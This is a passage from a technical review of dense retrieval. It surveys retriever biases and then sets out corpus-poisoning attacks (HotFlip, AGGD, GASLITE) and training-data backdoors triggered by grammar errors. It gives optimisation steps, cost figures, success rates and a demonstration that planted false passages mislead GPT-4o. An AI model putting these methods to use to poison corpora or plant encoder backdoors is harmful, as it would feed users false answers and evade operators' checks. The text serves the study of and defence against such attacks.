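| ReasonEmbed (8B) | 48.3 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

The best dense retrievers now beat BM25 by more than 20 points on BEIR. Part of this lead may come from developers' familiarity with the benchmark, which has been public since 2021 and on which they compete. BM25 still wins on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on debatable questions. All retrievers still score low on BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning about subjects such as economics and code, and on BrowseComp-Plus, which has long web documents.

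Some of the gains also came with weaker results on other tasks. ReasonEmbed, trained for reasoning questions, leads on BRIGHT but scores only 48.5 at finding duplicate Quora questions, where Qwen3 and GTE score about 89. Li and colleagues call this a "specialization tax". Their 30 datasets do not include EntityQuestions. The closest is DBPedia, an entity-search collection on which every dense retriever beat BM25, but each retriever's single score does not separate rare entities from well-known ones.

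The same study measured how much results worsen when the wording of a query changes, as a fraction of the original score: (s_original − s_changed) / s_original. Changing one character, or swapping two, in one word of each query lowered Contriever's score on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, by about 42%. The three general-purpose models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost only 6 to 12%. ReasonEmbed, which is also built on a large language model, lost about 27%, so that base alone does not make a retriever robust to typos. Within a family, larger models lose less. On Natural Questions, typos lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's score by 17.4% and the largest's by 10.1%.

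Progress on synonyms has been much slower. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered scores on MS MARCO by 22 to 27%, and the newer models did little better than the older ones. Automatic paraphrases lowered scores by 13 to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions average 17.6 words, compared with six for MS MARCO, so they have more words to compensate for a changed one. Some of the drop is probably due to poor substitutions. In one example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which a person might also find odd.

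### Short passages, early mentions and exact names

A retriever can also rank a passage without the answer above one that has it. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, studied why, using Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. The team built pairs of documents that differ in one respect, with 250 questions per test. Retrievers gave higher scores to

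- the document that spells the name exactly as the question does ("Seyhun" and not "Houshang Seyhoun");
- the document with the answer in its first sentence, compared with the same text with the answer at the end;
- the answer sentence alone, compared with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article;
- the document with two extra sentences that name the person or thing, compared with two neutral ones.

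The study reports each effect as a paired t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above about 2 is statistically significant. For Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers in the study, the exact-name test gave 16.6. Dividing this by √250 gives an average difference of about 1.05 standard deviations of the differences, which is a large effect.

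Both documents in each of these pairs contain the answer, so ranking either one first is not an error. The team therefore combined the biases in a harder test. One document, the foil, gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence about the subject that lacked the answer. The other had the answer sentence between two copies of the same four sentences from an unrelated article. For the question of who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, the foil gave the title twice and then used it again in a sentence about mixed reviews. Six retrievers scored the document with the answer higher than the foil in only 0.4 to 2.4% of cases.

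Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text dilutes the evidence when an encoder compresses a whole document into one vector. The padded document is an extreme case that few real passages resemble. Comparing two documents also does not show how often a foil would outrank every good passage in a corpus of millions. The team also examined 60 retrieval errors that did not involve constructed pairs, and linked 33 to long documents, 11 to exact name matching and only two to position. The position effect is strong in the controlled test but may cause few errors in practice.

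### Text written by language models

Several earlier studies reported that neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Two studies from 2026 trace most of this preference to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human passages with rewrites of them by the language model Llama 2, then compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO's relevance labels.

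Training on MS MARCO reversed Contriever's preference for human-written passages over machine-written ones on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Before this training, it ranked the right human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries and the right machine-written one first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Their sum rose from 50.4% to 55.0%, so the training that introduced the bias also made Contriever better at finding relevant passages. E5, another retriever, already had a strong bias towards machine-written text on SciFact, and the same training reduced it.

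In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. For the five retrievers whose developers relied on relevance labels, all 70 results leaned towards machine-written text, 61 of them significantly. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers without such labels gave mixed results, and one, BCE, leaned towards human text on 12 datasets. The preference for short passages doesn't fully explain the bias towards machine-written text, which persisted when the team made the machine-written passages longer than the human ones.

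The two studies disagree about why the bias arises. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than the rest, and so do machine-written passages. A contrastive loss rewards any feature that separates correct passages from wrong ones, so an encoder could learn to treat fluent text as relevant. But Huang and colleagues measured a correlation of at most 0.033 between predictability and retrieval score, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in score. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retriever's own encoder and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. There is good evidence that relevance training causes the bias, but only weak evidence that fluency explains it.

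### How an author could use these errors

An author who can guess the question can write text that exploits any of these weaknesses without access to the model. Researchers have mostly measured the weaknesses rather than attacks that exploit them.

| Weakness | What an author could do | What the studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rare names, unfamiliar subjects | Write about a little-known person or product, where the right passage is likely to rank low | Sciavolino and colleagues and *BEIR* measured ordinary errors only |
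| Short, early, repeated and exact mentions | Open with the exact name, repeat it, give the false answer and stop | Fayyaz and colleagues tried this against one prepared document per question |
| Typos and synonyms | Build a page around a common misspelling or alternative name | Li and colleagues measured how much results worsen, not what a planted page gains |
| Machine-written text | Have a language model rewrite a false page | Huang and colleagues and Xion and Nejdl used rewrites meant to keep the original meaning |

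Fayyaz and colleagues demonstrated this most directly with an attack that added a false sentence to each foil. For example, the passage about Assassin's Creed Unity named Electronic Arts as the publisher instead of Ubisoft. Five of the six retrievers scored the false document higher than the true one every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the true document, 64.8% with no document and 30.8% when given the false one. The prompt contained only one document and told the model to answer from it, so a system that supplies several passages might do better.

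Combining dense retrieval with BM25 would offer little protection against this kind of text, because exact names, repetition and short length can also raise a passage's BM25 score. Typos can also serve as planted triggers, but that requires tampering with the encoder's training data.

### Will better training solve both problems?

Better training should help somewhat against attacks, because an attacker can use the same shortcuts that cause ordinary errors. If repetition no longer raised a page's score, repeating a name would not help a planted page. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias towards machine-written text by balancing the negatives during training and by removing the part of each vector that lies along the direction associated with the bias.

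Training lowers the average loss on the examples that developers collect, but an attacker can write text unlike those examples. Training Contriever on MS MARCO improved its average accuracy but introduced a new bias that an author could exploit. Training meant to fix a specific weakness can also fail. Li and colleagues found that retrievers whose vectors all point in similar directions cope worse with typos and synonyms, so they trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out. The average cosine similarity on one dataset fell from 0.801 to 0.139, but the model became no more robust to changes in wording.

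A retriever's average benchmark score is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. GTE and Linq have nearly the same BEIR average (62.8 and 62.2), but fifty passages optimised against each model reached the top 20 for none of the HotpotQA test questions with GTE and for 43.8% with Linq. GTE's result shows that an accurate retriever can resist this attack, although its developers have not published enough about its training to explain why.

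Even a retriever without any of these biases would not reject a clear, well-written passage for answering the question falsely, and more training on relevance labels would make it better at finding such passages.

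## Corpus poisoning

An attacker who knows the exact wording of a question can plant a passage that imitates it. But people word their questions in ways the attacker can't foresee, so to reach everyone who asks about a subject, they need a passage that also ranks high for unseen questions. Researchers build such passages with an optimisation program that changes the text one word at a time and keeps the changes that raise the passage's score across a set of sample questions.

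### One passage for many questions

Suppose the attacker has n sample queries, q₁ to qₙ, and can run both of the retriever's encoders, E_Q for queries and E_P for passages. Zhong and colleagues search for the text a with the highest average similarity to the sample:

maximise (1/n) · [ E_Q(q₁) · E_P(a) + … + E_Q(qₙ) · E_P(a) ]

Every term contains the same passage vector, so the sum simplifies to a single dot product, m · E_P(a), where m is the mean of the n query vectors. The attacker can therefore optimize the passage against m alone.

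In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) derive the same target from the attacker's goal of placing a passage in the top k for as many queries as possible. For each query, the planted passage has to outscore the passage currently at rank k. An attacker who cannot read the corpus does not know those scores, so the best remaining option is to maximize the planted passage's average score across queries.

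Three queries with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a mean of (0.80, 0.47). If the best genuine passage scores 0.95 for each query, a planted passage must score above 0.95 to rank first for any of them.

| Query | Genuine passage | Planted: direction of the mean, length 1 | Planted: halfway between the last two queries, length 1 | Planted: direction of the mean, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
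| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 2.59 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.76 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 2.78 |

The unit vector that points along the mean has the highest average similarity to the queries, but it ranks first for only one of them, while the halfway vector has a lower average and ranks first for two. The average is therefore only a proxy for the attacker's goal, though it seems to be a good one. Ben-Tov and Sharif tracked both during their attacks and found that they rose together.

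Under the dot product, the attacker can make the planted passage rank first for all three queries by lengthening its vector. A length of 3 does this, and 1.11 would be enough. Cosine similarity ignores length, so to rank first for all three queries the attacker would need two passages, one at (1, 0) and one at the halfway point.

Attackers sort their sample queries into groups before writing any passages. They usually use k-means, which groups queries with nearby vectors, and then optimise one passage for each group's mean vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best possible grouping is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Of the practical methods they compared, k-means usually did best.

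### Finding the words

The attacker now knows where the passage's vector should lie, but still has to find a text that the encoder maps there. Trying every text is infeasible because there are about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token texts, according to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024).

Zhong and colleagues narrow the search with HotFlip, a method from 2018 for fooling text classifiers. Inside the encoder, each token starts as an input vector e. The gradient g is a list of numbers that shows how quickly the passage's score would change if each number in e changed slightly. If the attacker replaces token t with token t′, the score should therefore change by about

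(e_t′ − e_t) · g

With a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), a current token at (0.1, 0.4) and a candidate at (0.5, 0.2), the predicted change is 0.4 × 0.3 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.14. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

The program starts from a random passage of 50 tokens. At each step, it picks a random position, tries the 100 tokens with the best estimated scores there, runs the encoder to get their actual scores, and keeps the best one. Zhong and colleagues run 5,000 steps for each passage.

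The real scores matter because the estimates are rough. Su and colleagues found that the token with the best estimate was the best replacement only 9% of the time, and that the best replacement was among the top ten estimates 58% of the time. They also note that HotFlip can waste steps by drawing the same unpromising position again. Their method, AGGD, takes the five best candidates at each of 30 positions, whereas HotFlip would take 150 candidates at a single position. If none of the candidates helps, AGGD moves on to the next five at each position.

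The finished passages are gibberish except for a few words related to the targeted questions. For a group of basketball questions, such as who has more NBA championships, Zhong and colleagues' passage includes "rookie", "bulls" and "russell" among fragments about bracelets and elk.

### The first broad results

Earlier attacks on retrieval had mostly edited a passage to change its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues tested whether a handful of new passages could rank highly for questions in general. They optimised the passages on training questions, then measured the attack success rate as the share of separate test questions for which at least one of these passages ranked in the top 20. For Natural Questions, they used a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages.

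Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, later reran the same code. Each cell below shows the original figure, then the rerun figure. Contriever is trained without labelled question-passage pairs, and Contriever-MS is the same model further trained on MS MARCO.

| Top-20 attack success on Natural Questions, % (original / repeated) | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
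|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |

A single nonsense passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of the questions with Contriever and for none with DPR. DPR became more vulnerable as the attackers added passages. With 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the corpus, the success rate was at least 50% on all of these models.

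The replication confirmed most of the pattern but not the numbers for Contriever-MS. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original 0.5%, but had received no reply when they asked about it. A single typo can't explain the whole difference, because all six Contriever-MS figures were higher in the replication. On MS MARCO, for example, fifty passages reached 95.3% of the questions, compared with 34.9% in the first paper. Further training on labelled data therefore protected Contriever much less than the first paper implied.

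Passages optimised on Natural Questions also worked in other collections. Zhong and colleagues inserted their fifty Contriever passages, unchanged, into seven new corpora and one they had already used. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of those in a Quora collection and 69.6% in ArguAna, a set of debate arguments.

These questions might have resembled some of the training questions. To check, the team inserted for each one only the passage that worked best on the most similar training question. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, the success rate fell from 76.1% to 25.2%. Most of the successes there therefore depended on passages optimised for other subjects, and a passage optimised against Contriever can apparently score high for almost any question.

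An attacker usually wants the retrieved passages to convey a message rather than gibberish. The team started each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan about chemtrails and optimised only the rest. With Contriever, a single such passage appeared in the results for 11.7% of the questions, and at least one of ten appeared for 59.6%. The slogan weakened the attack because its words pull the passage's vector towards a subject that few of the questions are about.

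In the same tests, the multi-vector retriever ColBERT was harder to attack than Contriever or DPR with passages of equal length. An attack using fifty 50-token passages succeeded on 11.5% of Natural Questions queries. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%, close to the original figure for DPR trained on Natural Questions.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because a planted passage competes with fewer others in a small corpus. Su and colleagues report that one AGGD passage was retrieved for 80.92% of Natural Questions queries with ANCE, about 15 points more than HotFlip. That implies about 66% for HotFlip, but the table lists 1.0% for one HotFlip passage against the same retriever. The main reason for the difference is probably that Su and colleagues tested against a random sample of 10,000 passages. Their result is good evidence that AGGD searches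 better than HotFlip, but we can infer little from it about how ANCE would fare in a corpus of millions.

### Why BM25 was unaffected

Zhong and colleagues also attacked BM25 by maximising a passage's average BM25 score over each group of queries. This produced passages such as the word "what" repeated fifty times. None of the fifty passages reached the top 20 for any question. The gibberish passages made for Contriever had no effect on BM25 either.

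BM25 should resist corpus poisoning because most of a passage's score comes from rare words it shares with the query. The rare words in one question (such as "Fleetwood") are useless for the next, and a fifty-token passage has room for very few of them. An encoder doesn't have this limit, because a passage can lie fairly close to thousands of queries in vector space without sharing a word with most of them.

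But the attack was weak. BM25 adds almost nothing to a passage's score for further repetitions of a word, so replacing one of the fifty "what"s with any other word from the queries would have raised the average score. A passage with fifty different query words would have been a fairer test, although it would probably still have failed against questions spanning every subject.

The experiment also covers only attacks aimed at all queries. An attacker who targets a single question can copy its rare words into a short passage, which BM25 will rank high. Adding BM25 to a dense retriever should therefore protect against indiscriminate gibberish, but much less against a malicious page about one product.

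### How much the attacker knows about the questions

Few attackers would want to capture every question. A company promoting a phone cares about questions on phones. Ben-Tov and Sharif built their attack, GASLITE, to compare such aims, and distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- the attacker knows the exact query;
- the attacker knows the subject, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and has a sample of queries about it;
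- the attacker knows almost nothing, and has only a sample of queries on all kinds of subjects.

In all three cases, the attacker has the encoder's weights but cannot read the corpus. Each adversarial passage opens with a fixed message, and GASLITE optimises the 100 tokens after it.

GASLITE improves on HotFlip in several ways. It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered versions of the passage, which makes the estimates more reliable, and it replaces up to 20 tokens per round. It also discards any token sequence that would turn into different tokens when the passage is saved as text and read by the encoder. HotFlip edits tokens directly and can produce such sequences. An attacker can insert only text, so Zhong and colleagues' method is less effective in practice. In one test on Harry Potter queries, GASLITE's success rate fell from 84.6% to 74.4% when it did not discard these sequences.

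Corpus poisoning is easiest when the attacker knows the exact query. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to attack 50 queries, one at a time, on nine retrievers, and the passage it crafted ranked first among the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO in every case.

The attack by subject targeted eight words that recur in MS MARCO's queries, including "iPhone", "vaccine", "sandwich" and "Boston". The attacker got half of the queries containing each word, and the researchers measured success on the other half, this time counting only the top 10 results. The broadest attack used 100 passages optimised on 25,000 sample queries and was tested on about 7,000 others.

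| Top-10 attack success, % | Similarity | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages | All subjects, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
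| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Ten poisoned passages, about one in every 880,000 in the corpus, appeared in the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. On average, they appeared for around 60% of queries, compared with 16% for ten passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method and 1% for passages filled with sample queries, the dense-retrieval equivalent of keyword stuffing.

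Some of the unseen queries were close to ones the attacker had, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. For two subjects, Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore separately measured success on the 30% of unseen queries least similar to the attacker's. Success fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage", so most of the effect seems to carry over to new queries.

Attacking all subjects at once worked far less well. On retrievers other than the two Contriever models, 100 passages reached between 0.5% and 18.6% of the queries. The embeddings of the sample queries point in many directions, so each passage has to cover a wide group of queries and is close to few of them. The earlier finding that a few passages can capture almost every question holds for Contriever, but most other retrievers would require many more passages.

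The narrower attack worked even against competition from genuine pages. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand, iGASLITE, and wrote an advertisement promoting its ability to delete the owner's most important photos to free up space. They added it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real brands, and used E5 to search the corpus with questions a phone buyer might ask. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised versions did so for 76.2% of the unseen questions. By comparison, passages mentioning the iPhone or Apple, of which the corpus holds about 115,000, appeared in the top ten for 75.0%.

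### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

When an attacker inserts ten passages on one subject, the attack's success rate ranges from 26.5% on aMPNet to 100% on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this difference to the similarity measure and the shape of the embedding space.

With a dot-product retriever, an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer, as in the example with length 3. How much longer depends on the model. When Li and colleagues attacked ArguAna, their passages had an average vector length of 8.51 with Contriever, against 1.69 for ordinary passages. With Dragon+, a newer dot-product retriever that resisted the attack well, the averages were 70.87 for their passages and 65.65 for ordinary ones. Nobody has explained why Contriever allows a much larger relative increase than Dragon+. An operator can filter out passages with unusually long vectors, but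 an attacker can try to keep them short.

In the table, ten passages reach an average of 79% of queries across the four dot-product retrievers and 52% across the five cosine retrievers. The two Contriever models account for most of this gap. Without them, the dot-product average is 58%, and Arctic and E5, which use cosine, are easier to attack than ANCE and mMPNet, which use dot product.

The other explanation concerns how evenly a model spreads its vectors. If 768-dimensional vectors pointed in all directions equally, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity close to zero, typically around 1/√768, or 0.04. In many encoders unrelated texts score much higher because all the vectors crowd into one region, a property called anisotropy. E5's vectors are much more crowded than MiniLM's, and E5 is easier to attack. A passage near the middle of a crowded region is fairly close to every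 query. However, genuine passages are in that region too, which raises the score a planted passage has to beat, so crowding need not help the attacker in every model.

The last column of the table helps separate two reasons a model may resist the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how an attack would do if each passage's vector matched its group's mean perfectly, whether or not any text has that vector. For MiniLM, 100 such vectors would reach only 1.3% of the queries, so a better search for words would hardly help. The attacker would need more passages or a narrower subject. For Arctic, the ideal vectors would reach 81.1%, but GASLITE's real passages reached 18.6%. The difficulty of finding the right words protects Arctic, and a better search method could remove that protection.

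These are correlations across nine models that also differ in training data and design, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the causes to later work. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between aMPNet and mMPNet, which start from the same pretrained model. The dot-product version is twice as easy to attack with ten passages, but the two models were also trained differently and form their vectors from the tokens in different ways.

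Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the ten-passage attack on three newer models, and it reached 53.5% of the queries with GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 20.3% with Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first two figures fall within the range of the older retrievers, and Stella's is somewhat below it. This spread suggests that wide gaps like the one between GTE and Linq in the 2026 comparison of language-model-based retrievers are typical of the field, and that a model's age predicts its resistance no better than its accuracy does.

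### Costs, and attacks without sample questions

With the original HotFlip code, Li and colleagues needed about four hours on a data-centre GPU to make one 50-token passage, because the code compared the passage with a whole batch of queries at each step. They replaced the batch of queries with its mean vector, which gives the same average score from a single comparison, and processed the work in larger batches. These changes cut the time to 15 minutes and left the success rates about the same, or higher for DPR and ANCE. GASLITE takes around 50 minutes per passage on a gaming graphics card, so ten passages about one subject would take roughly nine hours. The attacker only has to generate the passages once and can then plant them in any corpus that uses the same encoder.

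Attackers may find it harder to get a sample of real queries, because search companies keep them private. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead had a language model write about 250 queries for each subject and used those in the attack. The results varied with the quality of the invented queries, but for some models and subjects they were about as good as with real ones.

Li and colleagues used no queries and instead crafted passages to match the mean vectors of groups of passages from the corpus. They tested the attack on ArguAna, which has 8,674 passages, and FiQA, a finance collection with 57,638. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus, about one in ArguAna and six in FiQA, reached the top 20 for over 80% of the questions with both Contriever models. The attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+. Unlike GASLITE, it requires some of the corpus, but anyone can collect passages from a search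 system by using it.

Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also start from passages but search over token vectors. They first train a model to turn an encoder's token vectors back into words, an idea related to the Vec2Text method for recovering text from stolen embeddings. The model recovers about 99% of the tokens in new text. They then take a passage that already ranks high and adjust its token vectors to change the recovered words while keeping the passage's overall vector in place. The resulting text has no particular meaning but lies close to the original in vector space.

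This takes about two minutes per passage, roughly a quarter of the time the faster version of HotFlip needed on the same hardware. The passages also have much lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Their average on Natural Questions was 231, compared with 8,022 for HotFlip, which makes them harder to catch with a filter for gibberish.

Li, Lupart and colleagues describe their method as equal to HotFlip in effectiveness. Their figures support this for the top 50 but not for the top 10, where HotFlip did better on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, HotFlip put its passage in the top 10 in 77.3% of cases, compared with 49.0% for the new method. The new method is faster and produces less conspicuous text, but the attacker can't choose what the passage says, so it can only produce useless results.

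### Does the attacker need the weights?

Nearly all of these attacks are white-box. An operator could reasonably object that outsiders do not have a production system's weights, so the results apply only in the laboratory.

The evidence on transfer supports the objection. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages made for one model on another, the passages affected fewer than 0.5% of questions, even between Contriever and Contriever-MS. Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers in every combination, and most success rates were 0.0%. Ben-Tov and Sharif found some transfer between related models, such as E5 and Arctic, which its developers trained on top of E5. Transfer worked better for narrow targets than for broad ones. On most datasets, the more natural passages of Li, Lupart and colleagues transferred to four other ranking models more often than HotFlip's did. An attacker who guesses the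 wrong model will therefore usually fail, and an operator who trains an open model further gains some protection, though not reliably.

But many operators use open models as they download them. MiniLM in the table is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Ben-Tov and Sharif found it in more than 70,000 code projects on GitHub by February 2025, and the chat application OpenWebUI uses it by default. They also note that seven of the ten best retrievers on a public leaderboard in 2025 were open. To attack a system built on one of these, the attacker needs only the model's name, which is often in the documentation. An attacker who doesn't know the name could plant a set of passages for each of the handful of popular models.

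A commercial embedding service doesn't expose gradients, but any customer can embed a trial text and measure how close it comes to the target. An attacker could automate this to search for words that bring the text closer, though more slowly than with gradients. The studies above tested transfer between models, not this kind of search, so they don't show how secure such services are.

An attacker who knows the exact query can append it to the malicious message, which requires no computation and no access to the model's weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with 50 queries. On the nine older retrievers, the passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of the queries, depending on the retriever. On Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, it reached the top ten for every query and ranked first for 98%, slightly more often than the passages GASLITE had optimised with full access to the model.

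## Tampered encoders and the text that embeddings reveal

Corpus poisoning does not change the encoder, so the attacker has to search for text that it already scores highly. An attacker who can influence training can instead teach the encoder to prefer a certain kind of text.

### How correctly paired examples plant a backdoor

Long and colleagues tamper with training data by adding grammar errors to both the question and its passage in some of the pairs. Every question is still paired with a correct passage, so the data contains none of the mismatched pairs that a developer checking for tampering would probably look for. One altered question reads "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?", and its passage still describes the film but now calls it "an 1976 American science fiction action films".

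Long and colleagues modeled the errors on those of real writers. They used NUCLE, a collection of essays by learners of English in which 27 types of error are marked and corrected. They counted how often learners wrote each wrong form in place of the right one, dropped the rare cases, and inserted errors at matching frequencies.

An altered question's correct passage contains grammatical errors and most of its negatives don't, so the encoder can lower its contrastive loss by placing ungrammatical questions near ungrammatical passages, regardless of topic. The attacker then plants ungrammatical passages in the corpus, and any user who makes a grammar mistake can trigger the backdoor.

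A small calculation shows how much the choice of negatives matters. Suppose the encoder gives every passage the same score, then learns to add a bonus b whenever the question and the passage both contain errors. If j of the K negatives contain errors, the probability of the correct passage for an altered question is

e^b / ( (1 + j) · e^b + K − j )

With 128 negatives that are all free of errors, a bonus of 5 raises this probability from 0.008 to 0.54. If there are instead 127 in-batch negatives and the attacker has altered a fifth of all pairs, about 25 of the negatives also contain errors, which makes the errors a much less useful shortcut. The same bonus then raises the probability to only 0.037, and no bonus can push it above 1/26, or 0.038.

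### What the grammar errors achieved

In the main experiment, Long and colleagues altered 20% of DPR's training examples. They also drew 10,000 passages at random from the 21 million in the Wikipedia corpus, added errors to them, and used them as the attacker's passages. They tested each question in its original form and with grammar errors.

| % | Attack success, clean questions, top 5 | Attack success, ungrammatical questions, top 5 | Attack success, ungrammatical questions, top 50 | Accuracy of untampered DPR, clean questions, top 5 | Accuracy of backdoored DPR, clean questions, top 5 |
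|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.5 | 52.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0.8 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 18.9 | 46.0 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| WebQuestions | 0.3 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4 | 8.8 | 31.1 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

On SQuAD, the backdoored model returned a planted passage among its top five results for more than half of the ungrammatical questions. An operator who tested it on well-written questions would find almost nothing wrong.

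Some of this might happen without tampering, since an ordinary encoder could place ungrammatical questions near ungrammatical text. The main DPR results don't include the untampered model's performance on ungrammatical questions, but a shorter test with Contriever does include this comparison. A planted passage reached the top five for 8.9% of ungrammatical questions with the tampered model and 1.6% with the untampered one. It reached the top 25 for 35.5% and 8.9%, respectively. For Contriever, at least, the tampering accounts for most of the effect.

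A single type of error can also work as a trigger, though some types work much better than others. On WebQuestions, the top-5 success rate was 20.4% for wrong verb forms and 2.2% for wrong prepositions. Replacing words with synonyms gave 20.2%, although many such replacements would not count as grammar errors.

Having ChatGPT paraphrase each question before the search cut the attack's top-5 success rate from 6.6% to 0.1% in a smaller version of the WebQuestions experiment. Long and colleagues doubt that developers would take this step without knowing of the attack, but a system in which a language model rewrites questions for other reasons would have the same protection.

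### Why hard negatives made the attack stronger

On WebQuestions, the success rate depended heavily on which negatives the victim used in training, a choice the attacker doesn't control.

| Negatives for each question | Top-5 attack success, clean questions, % | Top-5 attack success, ungrammatical questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 127 in-batch, altered passages removed | 1.0 | 8.4 |
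| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 127 in-batch and 128 hard | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| 63 in-batch, altered passages removed, and 64 hard | 7.2 | 50.1 |
| 128 hard | 14.5 | 59.9 |

BM25 picks the hard negatives from ordinary Wikipedia text, so nearly all of them are free of planted errors. In-batch negatives include the altered passages of other questions. Each time one of these is used as a negative for an altered question, the loss pushes the two apart. Long and colleagues tested this explanation by removing altered passages from the in-batch negatives. With 63 in-batch and 64 hard negatives, this raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 50.1%.

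The explanation seems incomplete, though. When all negatives were in-batch, removing the altered passages raised success only from 3.5% to 8.4%, even though no negative then contained planted errors. This is probably because in-batch negatives are mostly about other subjects, so the encoder can reject them by subject and gains little from detecting errors. Hard negatives are more difficult to reject this way, so the errors are more useful for picking out the correct passage.

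Training only on hard negatives also makes the backdoor easier to notice. Planted passages appeared in the top five for 14.5% of clean questions. Ungrammatical passages had almost never appeared as wrong answers in training, so the encoder could treat grammatical errors as a sign of relevance for any question. DPR's mixture of 127 in-batch and 128 hard negatives makes the attack less effective but hides the backdoor much better.

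### How realistic the attack is

Long and colleagues call their planted passages a "minimal" 0.048% of the corpus, but that is 10,000 passages, a thousand times as many as Ben-Tov and Sharif needed to reach most unseen queries about one subject on several retrievers. The number of passages seems to matter as well as their share. In the smaller experiment, 100 planted passages among 210,000, the same share, reached the top five for 6.6% of ungrammatical WebQuestions queries, compared with 12.5% at full scale. It would be very hard to add 10,000 ungrammatical passages to Wikipedia, but perhaps not to a corpus crawled from the open web.

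The attacker also needs a fifth of the training data, which for Natural Questions would be about 11,800 of the 58,880 pairs, and needs access to both the training data and the corpus of the same system. The attacker cannot choose which questions to affect, because the attack counts as successful on a query if any of the 10,000 passages appears, whatever that passage is about. The attack would be of little use for changing the answer to one particular question, but it would suit someone spreading spam. In the smaller experiment, planted film reviews worked at least as well as Wikipedia text.

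Few outsiders could alter a fifth of a training set. Someone who trains an encoder and gives it away controls all of it.

### Backdoored models that others download

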